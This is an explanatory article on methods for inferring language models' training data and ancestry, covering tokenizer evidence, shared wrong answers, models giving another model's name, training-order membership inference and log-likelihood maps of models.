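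These shares are not estimates of the corpus, however. Even a neutral opening favours some topics:

*P*(topic | opening) ∝ *P*(topic) × *P*(opening | topic)

If mathematics makes up 10% of a corpus and "Let's break this down." is five times as common there as elsewhere, mathematics will account for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the texts that start that way. All the families received the same openings, so this affects comparisons between them less than it affects the shares.

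Post-training distorts the results more, and differently for each model family. It rewards certain kinds of answers, so a model trained on thousands of programming problems may write about programming whenever the prompt doesn't give it a topic. When the researchers put an opening in the usual chat format, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss. Leaving out the format prevented that reply but didn't undo post-training's changes to the weights.

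OpenAI's documentation for the gpt-oss models describes pretraining data focused on science, mathematics and coding. The high share of technical text in the models' output fits that description, but post-training alone could also produce it. If the developer has released a base model, comparing its output with the assistant's would show how much post-training changed. Training data can also cover a topic well even if the model rarely brings it up. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of texts, yet they do not necessarily do worse than other model families on legal tests.

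This kind of sampling is also no use for finding one little-known person. Earlier, Tamsin Orrell's name appeared 640 times in Olmo 2's 4.61 trillion tokens. Even if all 256,000 texts ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens and matched that corpus perfectly, the expected number of mentions would be

256,000 × 4,096 × 640 / 4.61 trillion ≈ 0.15

Llama's outputs do contain some personal details. They sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, and the repeated phrases included links to people's Facebook and Instagram accounts. A link repeated hundreds of times in one output isn't evidence that it was common in the corpus, because each repetition makes the next more likely.

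### Rare tokens

A long phrase can become a single token only if it was common in the tokenizer's training text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined more than 1,600 tokens of at least three Chinese characters in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and related models. Some came from pornography and online gambling sites. The study used such tokens to estimate that this material makes up 2 to 3% of the Chinese text in open datasets such as mC4.

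Like merges, the tokens are evidence about the tokenizer's data, but a developer may have cleaned the text before training the model. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, so a gambling phrase in its vocabulary could be left over from the data used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer.

With open weights, an investigator can look for signs that the model itself trained on a token. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Many training methods shrink all weights slightly at every step, a practice called weight decay, and a token that appears in the text also receives other updates. If a token never appears and each step removes 0.003% of its embedding's length, then after 100,000 steps the remaining share is

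(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in training, so a token with a long embedding is more likely to have appeared often. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the open weights to argue that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many things affect an embedding's length and that only controlled experiments could settle the matter. The commenter added that the weight-decay argument fails if the model uses the same embeddings to read and predict tokens, because even a token that never appears then receives updates as the model learns not to predict it.

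### Matching word frequencies

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran controlled experiments on how the words in a corpus affect what a model does well. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on four public corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. For each pair of corpus and benchmark, they calculated

cross-entropy = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

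where *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share in the corpus. A lower value means a closer match.

Suppose three quarters of the words in a tiny test are "novel" and one quarter are "goal". In corpus A, "novel" is one word in 1,024 and "goal" is one in 4,096. In corpus B, these frequencies are swapped. The cross-entropy is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.5 bits for A and 11.5 bits for B, so A should suit the test better.

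Across the corpora, lower cross-entropy came with higher accuracy on every benchmark. The corpora also differ in quality and style, so Kim and colleagues then selected pages within a single corpus to match the words of seven benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, but accuracy on four others showed no such trend. The benefit therefore came from matching the pages to the benchmarks rather than from choosing generally better pages.

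The calculation requires the corpus, so it can't reveal the contents of a hidden one. An investigator could calculate how closely several public corpora match a set of tests, then see which corpus best predicts a closed model's strengths. But the developer may have trained on all of those corpora, and post-training on material similar to the tests would raise the same scores.

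## What shared wrong answers say about shared data

If two models both correctly give 1971 as the novelist Tamsin Orrell's birth year, this is little evidence that their developers collected the same text. Many pages give that year, and the models could have learned it from different ones. If both give 1968, that is stronger evidence of a connection, because few pages are likely to contain that mistake. Perhaps both corpora include the same faulty page, or one model was trained on the other's answers. Editors of ancient texts reason similarly when they treat a shared copying mistake as a sign that two manuscripts have a common source.

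The strength of this evidence depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose that unrelated models that get the year wrong say 1968 with probability *q*, and that two related models share an error from a common source 40% of the time and otherwise guess independently. If one model says 1968 and the other is also wrong, a match is more likely for related models than for unrelated ones by a factor of

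(0.4 + 0.6*q*) / *q*

The factor is about 41 if *q* is 1%, but only 1.6 if *q* is 40%, as it might be if a better-known novelist with a similar name was born in 1968.

### A score for shared errors

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li used the 400 questions at the fifth and sixth of the seven levels of difficulty to compare models' mistakes. The hallucination-similarity score is

score = questions with the same wrong answer / questions that both models answer wrongly

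A refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. In this invented example, three of the five questions count:

| Question | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrell's year of birth | 1971 | 1968 | 1968 | Yes, same error |
| Year of *The Salt Ledger* | 2009 | 2011 | 2007 | Yes, different errors |
| Year of her first novel | 2003 | 1999 | 2001 | Yes, different errors |
| City where she lives | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds | No, both right |
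| Year she won a prize | 2010 | Unknown | 2012 | No, one refusal |

The models share one error out of three, so the score is 0.33. Li divides the scores into three bands:

| Score | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and above | The same weights with different settings or light post-training |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Further training or distillation from a common ancestor |
| Below 0.10 | Separate training |

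The top band also requires the models to get largely the same questions right, and the bottom band requires at least ten shared failures. For models from different companies, pairs with at least ten shared failures had a median score of 0.00 and a mean of 0.02. Correct answers overlap much more. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained by different companies, but of the questions that at least one of them answered correctly, 56% were answered correctly by both.

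These are some of the results:

| Pair | Same wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 23 of 41 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 of 22 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 4 of 48 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 1 of 48 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 5 of 22 | 0.23 |
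| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 7 of 21 | 0.33 |
| ERNIE 4.5 and Llama 3 70B | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o | 6 of 13 | 0.46 |

Li concludes that OpenAI probably retrained its model for each release from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, that Google did the same for each Gemini generation, and that DeepSeek kept training one base model. The high score for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 fits Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, also scored 0.40 with Mistral Small and 0.36 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Li thinks Baidu trained it heavily on a mix of other models' outputs.

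### What the scores can't establish

The results within model families rest on only 7 to 71 shared failures per pair, as Li acknowledges. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had no matching wrong answers in 22 questions, but this would happen about one time in twenty even if their true match rate were 12.7%, which is in the middle band. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 95% interval for the match rate runs from about 2% to 24%, so neither pair's result rules out a common ancestor.

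Models with a known common ancestor can also have low scores. Li checked the method on six pairs in which one model is publicly known to derive from the other. Four of the pairs had at least ten shared failures, and three of those four scored below 0.10. One of the three was NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B and the model it came from, Llama 3.1 70B. They scored 0.08, although they shared 81% of their combined correct answers. Li suggests that heavy post-training changes how a model words its wrong answers.

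A low score is even weaker evidence that two developers collected different text. Successive Gemini models presumably train on much of the same data, yet they share almost no errors. A wrong answer about an obscure fact is usually a guess, and separate training runs can lead to different guesses even when the text is the same.

Some high scores between models from different companies could be due to chance. Li compared about 14,000 such pairs and listed those with at least ten shared failures and a score of at least 0.20. If unrelated models match on 2% of their shared failures, the probability of two or more matches in ten, enough for a score of 0.20, is about 1.6%. Among thousands of pairs, many would then make the list by luck.

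Luck can't explain ERNIE's six matches in twelve with Llama 3 70B. At 2% per question, the probability of that many is about 5 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to produce a match, and some probably have one tempting wrong answer that many models give. That seems to matter here, because Llama 3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen-Max also scored between 0.21 and 0.25 with one another. ERNIE may therefore have picked up errors that were already widespread, and the same few questions could account for all four of its high scores.

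Llama 3.1 70B also had scores of at least 0.30 with models from several other companies, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li attributes this to the many developers who used Llama to write training text. Another possible reason is that Llama usually declined to answer, and gave wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions at these two levels. Those may mainly be the questions with the most plausible wrong answers, which other models would give too.

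### Finding the source of a shared error

Suppose models A and B both say Orrell was born in 1968. An investigator can first count how many other models give the same year. If many do, the match is weak evidence of any special link between A and B. The investigator can also ask A and B about invented novelists with similar descriptions. If they often answer 1968 for those too, 1968 is a default guess. Questions about years are especially prone to such guesses. Li found that models wrongly answered 37 to 47% of questions about founding years but fewer than 1% of those about capitals.

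If the year isn't a default, the investigator can search the web and public corpora for Orrell's name near "1968". A page with that mistake, published before both models' knowledge cutoffs, would be a good candidate for the source. If A and B also repeat other unusual details from the page, they probably both trained on it or on a copy.

Text written by other models is harder to rule out as the source of a shared error. A developer may deliberately train on a rival's answers, which is called distillation, or its crawler may save web pages that quote them. Several developers may also use the same public collection of synthetic questions and answers. Searching those collections for the error would help, as would checking when it first appeared. If model A made the mistake first, no older page contains it, and model B makes it but B's predecessor didn't, then B probably learned it from A's output,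 though B's developer may have got that output from a public dataset or a web page rather than through distillation.

A developer could prepare a stronger test by adapting the canaries described earlier. It would invent 100 people, assign each a birth year at random from 50 possibilities, and train its model to give those years. A rival model that had never trained on that model's answers would match about two by chance, and ten or more only about one time in 30,000. The test works only if the list stays private and the rival asks the developer's model about those people, so the developer would need to place their names in questions that a rival is likely to send.

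Distillation also makes correct answers harder to interpret. If B learned Orrell's birthplace from A's answers, B's recall is evidence of what A's developer collected, and B's crawler may never have saved a page about her.

### Models that give another model's name

Some models also give wrong answers about themselves, naming another company's model when asked who they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models without a system prompt, asking each one 32 questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, some of them four times. In the results, 38 models named a different model at least once, although the introduction gives the number as 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, in 77% of its answers, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 39%. The rate was 27% for Step 3.5 Flash, 23% for Mercury 2 and 16% for the older DeepSeek V3.

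A later survey in 2026 covered 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a name that didn't match their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The first survey's figure was 37%, but it collected only 56 answers from each model, compared with 320 in the second, so the rise doesn't mean that the problem got worse. A model that misnames itself in 0.3% of its answers has a 16% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers and a 62% chance in 320.

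Distillation is one possible cause. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, of using about 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the later survey, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time, which fits the accusation better than a mix of names would.

A model can also pick up a name from ordinary web pages. Since late 2022, many web pages have included conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. If post-training teaches a model to act as an assistant but doesn't firmly teach it its own name, the most familiar assistant's name becomes a likely answer. A commenter on *Some models don't identify with their official name* pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022 call themselves Siri or Alexa, which is hard to explain by distillation.

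Claude's mistakes also suggest that a wrong name doesn't prove distillation. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and said in another that DeepSeek had developed it. If a wrong name did prove distillation, these answers would mean that Anthropic had distilled both ChatGPT and DeepSeek's model. Chinese web text that mentions DeepSeek's assistant seems a more likely source.

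The evidence from names and shared errors is mixed for Kimi. In Li's results, Kimi K2.6, which appears to share a base with K2.5, gave the same wrong answer as Claude Opus 4.7 on 4 of 10 questions. But it also gave the same wrong answer as GPT-5 on 7 of 21, so its factual errors don't point specifically to Claude. Training on Claude's conversations could have taught Kimi the name without teaching it many obscure facts.

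When the assistant versions of Olmo get their name wrong, they consistently call themselves ChatGPT. Their training data is public, so an investigator could search it for passages in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT and check whether those passages come from web pages or synthetic post-training text. For closed models, the wrong name shows at most that such text was somewhere in the training data. A small post-training dataset could be enough to cause the error, so the error is poor evidence about the much larger pretraining corpus.

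### Tracing a model to one training run

A more reliable test of common ancestry uses the order in which a model was trained on its texts. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) compares a model to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible, because each text leaves a trace that later training partly covers. When a colleague inserted a passage into the training of OLMo-2 7B, the model's loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then settled between 2.50 and 2.55. A finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in training, and a model built from its weights inherits this pattern.

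Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test for the pattern by calculating

*ρ* = rank correlation between log *p*(*x*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the suspected copy gives to text *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the text's place in the original model's training order. The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For small correlations among *n* texts, the test statistic is about *ρ*√*n*. With *ρ* = 0.01, it is 1 for 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.16). For a million texts it is 10, and *p* is about 10⁻²³. Subtracting the log-probabilities from an unrelated model removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are, and cuts the number needed by about a factor of ten.

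The developer shuffled the texts at random, so an independently trained model can follow their order only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of shared weights, but a negative one doesn't rule out shared data. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative, which is a problem for any test based only on similar answers.

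They tried the test on more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, and *p* was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Some of the Pythia derivatives that the test missed had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed a labelling error. A version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights is documented as trained on deduplicated text, but it matched the training order of the version without deduplication, with *p* around 10⁻⁶⁰.

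To run this test, the investigator needs the original model's training texts in order, which few developers publish. From the suspected copy, the investigator needs token probabilities, or enough replies to estimate them roughly. Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed two versions that need only text the suspected copy has written:

- One counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the original training data. It needs at least several hundred thousand tokens.
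- The other repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but someone has to pay for the retraining. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the median *p* was about 0.001, and a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more.

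Outsiders can't use any of these versions to compare GPT with Claude, because neither developer publishes its training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. It is also unclear how well the test would detect distillation. The derivatives they tested started from the original model's weights, but a model trained only on another model's replies may start from different weights.

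### Mapping models by the text they predict well

For open-weight models, an investigator can measure similarity without knowing anything about the training data. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, gave 1,018 models the same 10,000 passages from the Pile and recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to each passage. They estimated the distance between two models as

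distance ≈ ½ × variance of (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two models' log-probabilities for the same passage. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If model A's log-probabilities for three passages are −100, −200 and −300 and model B's are −110, −210 and −310, the difference is always 10, so the variance and the distance are zero. B is worse overall, but it finds the same passages relatively hard. If model C's are −100, −230 and −270, its differences from A are 0, 30 and −30. The variance is 600 and the distance 300, or about 0.45 bits per byte for passages of the length used in the study.

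Models with a common ancestor are often close together. Several models derived from Llama 3 8B were within 0.2 bits per byte of it. But training data can matter more than ancestry. The model nearest to DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model, at 0.19 bits per byte, was the base version of DeepSeek MoE 16B, which has a different design. The 7-billion-weight model's own chat version was 0.36 away. Google's CodeGemma 2B, a programming model from the Gemma family, was closest to programming models from other organisations.

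The map is therefore a poor test of ancestry, but it is useful for finding models whose training prepared them for similar kinds of text. An investigator studying biographies could replace the Pile passages with pages about different groups, such as British and Korean novelists, and see whether the models group differently for each. Like the loss-based tests of single pages, the method requires token probabilities, so it rarely works for closed models.
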